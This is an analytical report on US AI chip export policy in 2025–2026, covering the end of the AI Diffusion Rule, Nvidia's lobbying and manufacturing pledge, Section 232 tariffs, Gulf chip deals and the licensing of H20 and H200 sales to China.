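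BIS tried to fix this with a final rule, which it sent to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew on 13 March, as Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's published agenda had described a rule that would rescind only "portions" of the original.

Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the May 2025 announcement. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, GAO concluded on 12 May 2026 that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect". It also found that Commerce's blanket promise not to enforce the regulation was a rule too, and that the department should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. Commerce had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its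 discretion. GAO rejected this because the policy covered every exporter and was final. If Commerce had submitted the policy, Congress could have used a special procedure to vote on it. GAO cannot enforce its findings, and BIS still did not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the regulations on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), where it wrote that it had never enforced them. Copies of the regulations from August 2026 still contained the guidelines for validated end users because the whole framework remained law, even though BIS had decided not to apply it.

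The November rule removed "most" of the framework, according to Morrison Foerster, including several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. BIS kept an exception for companies that manufacture or store chips on their way to permitted customers. It also kept its worldwide authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. BIS had created the validated end user programme for data centres in October 2024, before the AI Diffusion Rule, so the end of that rule does not by itself end the programme.

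### How much of the outcome Nvidia explains

BIS dropped the rule without ever applying the quotas, as Nvidia had asked, and the reasons it gave were much like Finkle's. But complaints about bureaucracy and lost innovation appear in almost every industry campaign against a regulation, so the similar wording is weak evidence that Nvidia persuaded anyone.

The change of president is better evidence of how much Nvidia's campaign mattered. Nvidia failed to persuade the Biden administration, even with Microsoft and Oracle on its side, but succeeded with the Trump administration using essentially the same arguments against the same rule. If Biden's party had kept the White House, the rule would probably have taken effect, perhaps with larger quotas.

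Trump's officials also had their own reasons for dropping the rule, including the damage to foreign relations that BIS cited. Steptoe, another law firm, noted speculation that the administration would use access to chips in trade negotiations. Fixed quotas hinder such bargaining, and a president who likes to make deals country by country would have wanted to remove them whatever Nvidia thought. Chip agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates followed within days.

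Nvidia may still have helped persuade Trump's officials to abandon the rule rather than amend it. Biden officials said they had consulted Trump's team on the rule, according to press reports that Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025) cites, and the new administration waited almost four months after taking office to drop it. Trump's officials may have been undecided during that time, which is when lobbying is most useful. No public document shows that Nvidia helped persuade them, though, and the other objectors wanted much the same thing.

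Most likely, the election made the rule's defeat probable, and Nvidia, other companies and foreign governments made it nearly certain. Nvidia's victory was incomplete. Trump's BIS gave up on limiting the world's supply of computing power but returned to the problem of chips reaching China through third countries. The rule that formally ended the quotas in November 2026 introduced licence requirements for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers unusually likely routes for diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if exporters file reports. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, over the internet.

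## April 2025 onwards: promises to manufacture in the United States

On 14 April 2025, a month before BIS gave up on the AI Diffusion Rule, Nvidia announced plans to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States within four years. President Trump wanted companies to bring factories to America. He was also deciding several matters that affected Nvidia's sales, including tariffs on imported electronics and H20 exports to China.

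### What the $500 billion counts

The figure is the value of goods, not an amount Nvidia will invest. It covers everything Nvidia expects to sell into the AI supply chain, according to Fortune (2025), and largely reflects what the biggest cloud companies had committed to spend on their data centres. It also includes plans that were already under way. Some outlets misreported it. HotHardware's *Made In The USA* said Nvidia had committed to spend $500 billion, while GamesBeat wrote that Nvidia's partners would spend $500 million.

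Other companies do most of the manufacturing. Nvidia named five partners: TSMC for Blackwell chips in Phoenix, Amkor and SPIL for packaging and testing in Arizona, and Foxconn and Wistron for complete supercomputers in Houston and Dallas. Nvidia declined to tell GamesBeat whether it would own or run the factories, or how many jobs they would bring to those regions.

Counting output at its sale price makes the manufacturing look larger than it is. Each B200 chip adds its full price to the total, but making it costs only about a fifth of that. Most of the rest is Nvidia's margin.

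The $500 billion pledge is also small compared with Nvidia's sales. It averages $125 billion a year, while Nvidia's data centre revenue has since reached $107.6 billion in a single quarter. At that rate, $500 billion is less than five quarters of sales, so Nvidia could keep its promise and still have most of its products made abroad.

### How much exists by late 2026

| Stage | Planned US sites | Position in late 2026 |
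|---|---|---|
| Making the processors | TSMC in Phoenix | In production |
| Packaging them with memory | Amkor, SPIL and TSMC in Arizona | Still in Taiwan |
| Assembling servers | Foxconn in Houston, Wistron in Dallas | Nvidia expected mass production by mid-2026 |

Marquez (2025) reported in *TSMC Arizona now produces Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell chips for AI, supercomputers* that TSMC was increasing its output of Blackwell wafers in Phoenix by October 2025. Some of the first processors for the GB300, a later Blackwell product, followed in July 2026. Saleem (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that they then had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging.

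An AI chip cannot work without packaging. TSMC began early construction of its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona in 2026. Kevin Zhang, a TSMC executive, said the company aimed to have the capability there before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Nvidia's four-year pledge ends in April 2029, so the plant may contribute very little to it. TSMC is meanwhile adding three packaging plants in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, where two are already in mass production, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*.

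TSMC's Phoenix site is also a generation behind. Its one working factory uses a 4-nanometre process, which suits Blackwell, but Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, needs a 3-nanometre process. TSMC planned to start installing 3-nanometre equipment in its second Arizona factory at the end of 2026 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026) and is aiming for volume production there in the second half of 2027 (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026).

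Progress on servers is harder for outsiders to judge because Nvidia's announcement set no yearly targets. The company said the Texas plants would begin mass production in 12 to 15 months, between April and July 2026. That July, James (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* that America's AI supply chain "now starts and ends in the U.S.", which suggests that some assembly had begun.

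The United States still imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units, a category that includes servers, in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). That is more than the pledge would produce in an average year.

### Tariffs and the H20 in April 2025

On Friday 11 April, Trump's administration exempted phones, computers and other electronics from its new tariffs. Over the weekend, Trump played down the exemption and said he would still tax these products. Nvidia announced its pledge on Monday 14 April.

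Trump said that day that Nvidia had made the decision because of tariffs. The White House's *TRUMP EFFECT* (2025) also credited him, and said that Nvidia would make its supercomputers "entirely in the U.S.", which it still could not do in late 2026. Tariffs may well explain the timing of the announcement and some of the plans for Texas, but they cannot explain the Phoenix factory, because TSMC chose the site in 2020 and had reached volume production there by late 2024, before Trump returned to office.

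There is little evidence that Nvidia got anything for its pledge. HotHardware wrote that it was unclear whether Huang and Trump had discussed the plan, or whether it had helped ease the tariffs. NPR reported on 9 April, citing an unnamed source, that the White House had put new limits on the H20 on hold after Huang promised to invest in American data centres. But the government told Nvidia the same day that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, and on 14 April, the day of the pledge, that this requirement would last indefinitely, so any bargain Huang had made failed almost at once. Trump let H20 sales resume that summer, but he openly asked for a share of the revenue in return, not factories.

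### Deals with TSMC and Intel

The exchange is much better documented for TSMC. TSMC says its planned investment in Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. It added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes the second increase to the January 2026 trade deal with Taiwan, in which the United States also agreed to lower tariffs on Taiwanese goods.

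In August 2025 the US government agreed to acquire about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which was grant money it had already awarded but not yet paid. The next month, Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment in Intel, which helped a company the government now partly owned. Huang said the administration had played no part in Nvidia's decision.

Reuters' *Nvidia to produce AI servers worth up to $500 billion in US* presented Nvidia as the latest of several technology companies to back Trump's manufacturing drive. In its statement on Nvidia, the White House also listed pledges of $500 billion from Apple, $500 billion from a group led by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, and $100 billion from TSMC. These totals can overlap, because if OpenAI's group buys a Texas-built Nvidia server, the price could count towards both pledges.

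Nvidia therefore had good reason to make a pledge whether or not Trump offered anything specific in return. The pledge was easy to make because customers already wanted the goods, and a company that stayed silent would have stood out.

### The 2026 tariff on advanced chips

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. On 14 January 2026 Trump used it to put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of AI chips, under terms set out in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The group includes Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act*.

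Trump exempted chips for American data centres from the 25% tariff. He also exempted chips for repairs, research, startups, the public sector, and consumer and industrial uses outside data centres. The tariff therefore applies to little besides chips that are imported and then re-exported. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes it as falling on chips "not intended for use in the United States".

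The tariff is a practical way to collect the government's quarter of H200 sales to China, though it would be an odd way to encourage American manufacturing. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government needed to tax the chips when they entered the country. The day before, BIS had made those sales possible on condition that the chips were first independently tested in the United States. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, a refund known as drawback, but Trump ruled that out for these chips.

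The data centre exemption was valuable to Nvidia and its customers. A 25% tariff on all $143.2 billion of the imports that Hsiao counted would have cost about $36 billion in six months. That is an upper limit, since the tariff covers only certain chips and products containing them. Trump said the exemption was meant to support the growth of America's technology supply chain. He would have had that reason without any pledge from Nvidia, because a tariff would have made the data centres he was promoting more expensive.

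The exemption may not last. Trump told the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to report on the market for data centre chips by 1 July 2026 so that he could reconsider the tariff. The department had still not published a report in late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Stan cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association that ending the exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The association represents large cloud companies, which would bear much of the cost, so its estimate is probably high.

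Trump also planned a second phase, with a broader tariff and better terms for companies that invest in American chip production. In September Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would pay no duty and that others should expect tariffs, according to Yonhap's *Lutnick* (2026). This open offer of an exemption in return for manufacturing could give Nvidia's pledge a cash value that it lacked in 2025. Since Nvidia relies on other companies' factories, much would depend on whether the government decided that their output earned Nvidia an exemption.

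In November the US Trade Representative proposed separate tariffs on countries it accuses of overproduction, but left out semiconductors and IT equipment, according to 안 (2026), in *[美 과잉생산 관세]반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져…부담은 비(非)232조 품목으로*.

### Whether American factories would strengthen export controls

Moving production to the United States would add little to BIS's legal power, because the foreign direct product rules already cover Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips. BIS's jurisdiction over American-made chips would be simpler and harder for other governments to dispute, but it would apply to much the same sales.

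Enforcement might improve somewhat more, because a server assembled in Texas must leave through a US port to reach a foreign buyer, and customs officers could inspect it there and count the chips. A server assembled in Asia may never enter the United States, so BIS has to rely on company records and foreign governments. But a trader in Malaysia could resell a server from Texas as easily as one from Taiwan. The American plants will also probably supply mostly American data centres, in which case foreign customers' servers would still come from Asia.

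Making AI chips in the United States would mainly help in a crisis. Export controls are meant to keep the country ahead of China in computing power, but a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would cut off most of America's supply of new AI chips. According to Trump's January proclamation, the United States makes about 10% of its chips entirely at home. Production in Phoenix would not help much in a blockade until Arizona could also package the processors, and the processors would still need imported memory.

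American factories could also make strict export controls harder to pass. If plants in Arizona and Texas come to depend on foreign orders, Nvidia will be able to argue that new controls threaten American jobs, and legislators from those states will have reason to listen.

### The manufacturing theme in December 2026

Huang raised US manufacturing when he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 to answer questions about chips reaching China. "We are bringing advanced technology manufacturing back to the United States," he wrote in his statement (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*), in a passage describing Nvidia as an American company that employs thousands of Americans. He did not mention the $500 billion or any factory or date.

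Trump defended Huang the next day at the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona factory, according to *Trump defends Jensen Huang at groundbreaking for a new chip plant* (Gardenswartz, 2026). He also put TSMC's investment at $365 billion there, and *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reported a new commitment of $100 billion. TSMC then told Reuters that the total was still $265 billion, but the White House repeated the $365 billion figure on 5 December, according to *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (EconoTimes, 2026).

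## 2023 to 2026: sovereign AI and the chip agreements with Gulf states

Nvidia's biggest customers, the American cloud companies, are designing chips to replace Nvidia's. National governments are much less likely to do that. Since late 2023 Nvidia has courted them with "sovereign AI", its term for countries owning the computing infrastructure and models they use.

### What Huang tells governments to buy

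Huang told the UAE's AI minister at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence. He argued that a country's data contains its language, culture and history, so it should not leave others to turn that data into AI. He wants governments to build their own data centres, which he calls "AI factories", and to train models in their own languages. In Riyadh in May 2025 he said that "AI, like electricity and internet, is essential infrastructure for every nation", according to Value the Markets' *Nvidia to send 18,000 AI chips to Saudi Arabia*.

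The advice makes some sense, because a government with computers on its own territory can keep medical and tax records under its own law, and commercial developers may neglect a language with few speakers. But "sovereign" mostly means independent of foreign cloud companies and AI developers. A country that follows the advice still depends on Nvidia for its chips and on the US government for permission to import more of them.

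Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors in August 2025 that the company expected more than $20 billion from sovereign AI in fiscal year 2026, over twice as much as the year before. The forecast equalled roughly a tenth of Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2026. Nvidia has since reported its data centre sales as split between hyperscalers and everyone else, without showing governments separately.

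### Why worldwide licensing threatened these sales

Sovereign AI is a plan to sell to nearly every country, so a licence requirement for nearly every country would put most of those sales in the hands of US officials. Nvidia's first big Gulf deal, for 18,000 of its GB300 Blackwell chips, shows how tight the AI Diffusion Rule's quotas would have been. Each GB300 has a TPP of at least 40,000:

18,000 × 40,000 = 720 million

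One order would therefore have used at least 90% of Saudi Arabia's three-year quota of 790 million, unless the buyer had become a validated company.

Even without quotas, licensing lets officials delay a shipment until the buyer's government gives the United States something in return. Nvidia then waits for payment while the two governments bargain over other matters, as soon happened in the UAE.

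### The announcements of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, the day BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, Trump was in Riyadh with Huang and other executives. Nvidia announced the sale of 18,000 chips that day to Humain, an AI company the Saudi state had just launched. Humain planned to put the chips in a 500-megawatt data centre, but they would use only a small part of its capacity. In October 2026, Humain announced a plan for about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts, or roughly 3 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 18,000 chips need about 56 megawatts.

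Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, Trump and the UAE's president unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 leads the project. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The first part is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank.

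The agreement allowed the UAE up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year. Reuters reported at the time that a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

### From announcement to delivery

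The UAE deal then stalled for nearly five months. investingLive (2025), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, attributed the delay mainly to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who insisted that the Emiratis finalise their American investments before he approved any chips. Officials also had security concerns about China. The delay frustrated Huang and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI. Huang had the president's support and an ally in the White House, but he could not get the chips shipped while Lutnick objected.

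The US issued the first licences for the UAE in October 2025. G42 and Humain had to wait until 19 November, when the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, was visiting Washington. Huang and Elon Musk attended an investment forum with him and Trump that day. Hours later, the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*).

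These approvals were much smaller than the announcements. G42's 35,000 chips were 7% of the UAE's yearly maximum. Humain had said earlier on 19 November that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, but Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* shows that some would go to sites in the United States, which need no export licence.

| Buyer | Announced | Approved by the US | Delivered |
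|---|---|---|---|
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | 18,000 chips in May 2025; 600,000 in Saudi Arabia and the US in November 2025 | 35,000 in November 2025 | First shipment in December 2025, no number given |
| G42 and others (UAE) | Up to 500,000 a year | 35,000 for G42 in November 2025; no licence needed for approved buyers since July 2026 | First 200 megawatts due online in 2026 |
| Qatar | 300,000 in November 2026 | 300,000 in November 2026 | Approval too recent |

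Deliveries are the hardest to count. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced the company's first shipment on LinkedIn without giving a quantity (Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025)). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that its first deliveries would bring 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE online. At 3 kilowatts per GPU, that would take more than 60,000 chips, probably more than G42's licence alone allowed. A smaller Abu Dhabi company, Aleria, was deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips by August (CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026)).

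War has since complicated the plans. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. By September, according to Reuters' sources, the UAE was likely to spread the later stages of the campus across several sites, some underground. G42 said work was going as planned, and Ruth Berry of Nvidia gave the same assurance (Combs, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*, 2026). Humain's October plan runs into 2027, and 50 of its 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

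### The safeguards, and the July 2026 exemption

G42 made its first concession before Trump returned to office, when it removed Huawei equipment from its operations. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board. Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

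The November 2025 approvals came with security and reporting requirements, and BIS was to monitor compliance. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told Congress that G42 had also agreed to build a monitoring system for its clusters in the UAE. American officials could use it to check that nobody was using the chips in breach of US export rules. The system addresses remote access, which inspectors cannot detect by counting the chips in a building.

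In July 2026 BIS went much further in the UAE's favour. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), three kinds of buyer can receive advanced AI chips there without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

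Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence or a separate approval, and the bans on certain end uses still apply to all of them. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) noted that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, had this status.

The July rule sets no limit on the number of chips and lacks the detailed security and reporting requirements that the AI Diffusion Rule would have placed on validated data centres. Private agreements with G42 may contain similar terms, but BIS usually sets conditions through licences, and G42 no longer needs one. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States had got in return.

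BIS kept strong leverage over G42 and Core42 because their approvals expire on 6 April 2027, and both will have to apply again unless they have become American companies by then. G42 executives have since held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to Bloomberg, as cited by TNW. If they sell, the UAE's leading AI company will have given up national ownership to keep buying hardware that Nvidia markets as a route to sovereignty.

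### Huawei, China and the choice of partners

Trump's officials argue that China will sell AI chips to the Gulf if the United States does not, and that American sales would tie Gulf countries to American chips and cloud services. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls this approach "Compute Diplomacy". Humain's other purchases fit the argument to some extent. It has signed deals with Nvidia's competitors AMD, Qualcomm and Groq, all of which are American companies (Fortune, 2025).

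The claim about Chinese competition was weak when Trump signed the deals. Just Security found that China did not seem able to export nearly as many AI chips as the United States. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* agreed, and concluded that Washington could demand a lot in return because Gulf buyers had no other supplier. Huawei may become a serious exporter later, and customers who have built their systems around Nvidia's software will then be slow to switch. That is a reasonable argument for selling to the Gulf, but it does not require selling quickly or on easy terms.

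Diversion of chips to China is a real risk in the region. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* cites a source who told Reuters that organised smugglers had moved AI chips to China from the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore. But smuggled chips are more likely to come from small traders than from a large campus. A campus's chips sit in racks of 72 that someone can count, and G42 would lose far more by being caught than it could earn from smuggling.

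Critics have better reason to worry about Chinese remote access. Huawei and Alibaba's cloud business both operated in the UAE in 2025, and the Saudi oil company Aramco has spoken openly about using models from DeepSeek. A Chinese developer could rent Gulf computing power through a company with no visible Chinese owner. G42's monitoring system may detect this, but only if it records who the real customer is and American officials check those records.

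The third objection applies even if no Chinese company gains access to the chips. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the sales of cutting-edge chips to authoritarian states provoked more debate than any of Trump's other Gulf deals. Just Security reports that an unnamed US official suggested the world's most powerful AI training facility in 2029 could be in the UAE. The United States cannot take back chips it has already delivered, though it can refuse to send more.

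Much therefore depends on who runs each data centre. If Microsoft or Oracle operates it, an American company controls the logins and can cut off a customer. If a state-backed company operates it, Washington must rely on that company's promises and whatever monitoring it has accepted. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* compared four Gulf partnerships and found they differed significantly in how much operational control they gave the American side. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, critics also say the US conceded too much by raising the UAE's yearly limit from an earlier proposal of 100,000 chips to 500,000 without stricter security requirements.

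Some Democrats suspect that private interests influenced the terms. Shortly before Trump took office, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency venture of the Trump family. MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm, later used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. In the July 2026 rule, BIS said it intended to look favourably on applications involving MGX, a position Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026)). Helberg denied that the UAE had gained anything it could not otherwise have had, and TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

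### The draft worldwide licensing rule of March 2026

Trump had meanwhile made AI exports a policy goal. In July 2025 he ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to promote "full-stack" American packages, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers chips, data centres, models and applications together. The government can support the chosen packages with loans and diplomacy, but they must still comply with export controls. The programme suits Nvidia because its chips would be an obvious choice for most packages.

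In early March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Commerce officials had drafted a rule requiring companies to get American permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators (Bloomberg Government, *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales*, 2026). Existing controls covered about 40 countries, according to Capacity. The draft had several levels of licensing, depending on the amount of computing power. According to 3DTested, countries that wanted more than 200,000 chips might have had to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

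In a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware, the department confirmed that it was discussing how to formalise the approach it had taken in the Middle East. Less than a year after dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, it was considering a licence requirement about as broad. The main difference was that a large buyer could pay to exceed the threshold.

This would have been better for Nvidia than a fixed quota. A foreign fund that had to finance American data centres would probably have filled many of them with Nvidia chips, so Nvidia could have gained from both the foreign sale and the American investment. But the requirement would have made large foreign projects more expensive, and every big sale would have risked a delay like the one in the UAE.

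Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March, about a week after the report. The official posting gave no reason (Freifeld's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026)), and an administration official said only that discussions had been preliminary (Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026)). Nvidia had an obvious interest in the withdrawal, but so did every large foreign buyer, and the timing alone does not show who persuaded the department.

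The administration kept bargaining country by country. On 23 November 2026 it announced a "Super Intelligence Partnership" with Qatar, worth tens of billions of dollars in chip exports (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026)). Up to 200,000 of the 300,000 approved chips will go to American-owned data centres in Qatar, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). A week later, Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030.

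## 2025 and 2026: Huang's access to Trump and the H20 and H200 decisions

The US government bargained with the Gulf states over how many AI chips to sell them. The Trump administration also had to decide whether to sell China any good chips at all, and it changed its decision several times between April 2025 and January 2026. Huang saw Trump shortly before most of these decisions.

### April 2025: a licence requirement for the H20

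Huang met Trump at the White House on 31 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's cheap and capable model alarmed investors. In early April he attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where guests paid $1 million each, according to NPR. An unnamed source told NPR of a pause on H20 limits, but it was over by 9 April, when the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip in China.

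The government imposed the requirement by writing to Nvidia instead of publishing a rule. Nvidia told investors in a regulatory filing that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia had kept these features when it cut the H20's processing power to fit the 2023 thresholds. The government cited the risk that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the Commerce Department put the same restriction on AMD's MI308.

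Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments, a little less than it had first expected (Nvidia, 2025). Before the requirement took effect, it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s, about a tenth of that quarter's revenue. It could not ship another $2.5 billion.

### July and August 2025: the reversal and the 15% share

Huang met Trump again on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20, which had not changed since April.

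Officials publicly gave two reasons for allowing H20 sales to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had made the chip part of a trade deal over rare earth magnets. American carmakers and weapons makers need these magnets, and China had restricted their export in April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also called the H20 a bargaining tool, although he had told Congress in June that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths. Lutnick and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, also made a commercial argument that selling China an inferior American chip was better than leaving the whole market to Huawei.

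The Commerce Department did not begin issuing the licences until 8 August, two days after Huang returned to the White House, according to the Financial Times. The newspaper later reported, citing unnamed sources, that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. Trump confirmed the agreement on 11 August, saying that he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. He also called the H20 obsolete.

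Trump himself described negotiating the terms with Huang, which is unusually good evidence of Huang's role. But the deal earned little, as Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October, and a 15% share of that would be $7.5 million.

### October to December 2025: from the Xi summit to the H200

Huang wanted to sell China a version of Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation of chips. On his way to meet Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump said he might discuss it with Xi. After the summit on 30 October, he said they had discussed chips but not Blackwell, and that China would talk to Nvidia. Days later he said on television that China could not have the most advanced chips. The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed officials, that Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and trade negotiator Jamieson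 Greer had advised Trump against a Blackwell sale.

At the summit, China agreed to suspend its newest rare earth controls for a year, and Trump cut some tariffs. That truce made a smaller concession on chips easier. Huang met Trump on 3 December and said afterwards that they had discussed export controls. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds, and said he had told Xi.

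Trump said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers (quoted in ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security). Neither man explained in these statements why China should have the H200, which is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20, the chip the government had restricted in April 2025.

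### What the January 2026 rule allows

BIS turned the announcement into regulation with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule allows case-by-case license review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB per second |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 TB per second |
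| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6.0 TB per second |
| Ceiling in the rule | under 21,000 | under 6.5 TB per second |
| GB300 (Blackwell) | at least 40,000 | 8.0 TB per second |

BIS seems to have set the ceiling to fit AMD's chip, which leaves room for about a third more processing performance than the H200 has. The ceiling is far higher than earlier thresholds, but unlike with those, Nvidia could not easily design a new chip for China to fit just under it. The policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States. For each model, it also limits the total processing performance an exporter can sell to China to half of what it has shipped to American users. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so its limit would be zero.

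The 50% limit was generous for the H200. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that it would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026.

The exporter must also certify that:

- the sale will not delay any American order for advanced chips, and making the chips will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users
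- the buyer is not a military user and will screen anyone who rents the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment, in the United States, before export

The capacity condition could be very strict because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell on closely related processes. While Blackwell is scarce, almost any new H200 production arguably takes capacity from American customers. In practice, the condition's effect depends largely on how closely BIS checks the exporter's figures. The laboratory can confirm a chip's speed but not who will use it. Tang and Tran conclude that the other conditions are hard to audit once the chips are in China.

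The government collects its 25% through the 14 January import tariff when the chips arrive in the United States for testing, not through the BIS rule. The tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that shipments from abroad still face a presumption of denial, so an exporter cannot avoid the tariff by shipping straight from Taiwan.

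### Whether the government can take a share

The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court applied this clause to strike down a harbour charge on exports. The government had called the charge a fee for services, but it rose with the value of the cargo, not with the exporter's use of the harbour. A 15% share of revenue has the same defect, because it too rises with the value of the goods sold. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application.

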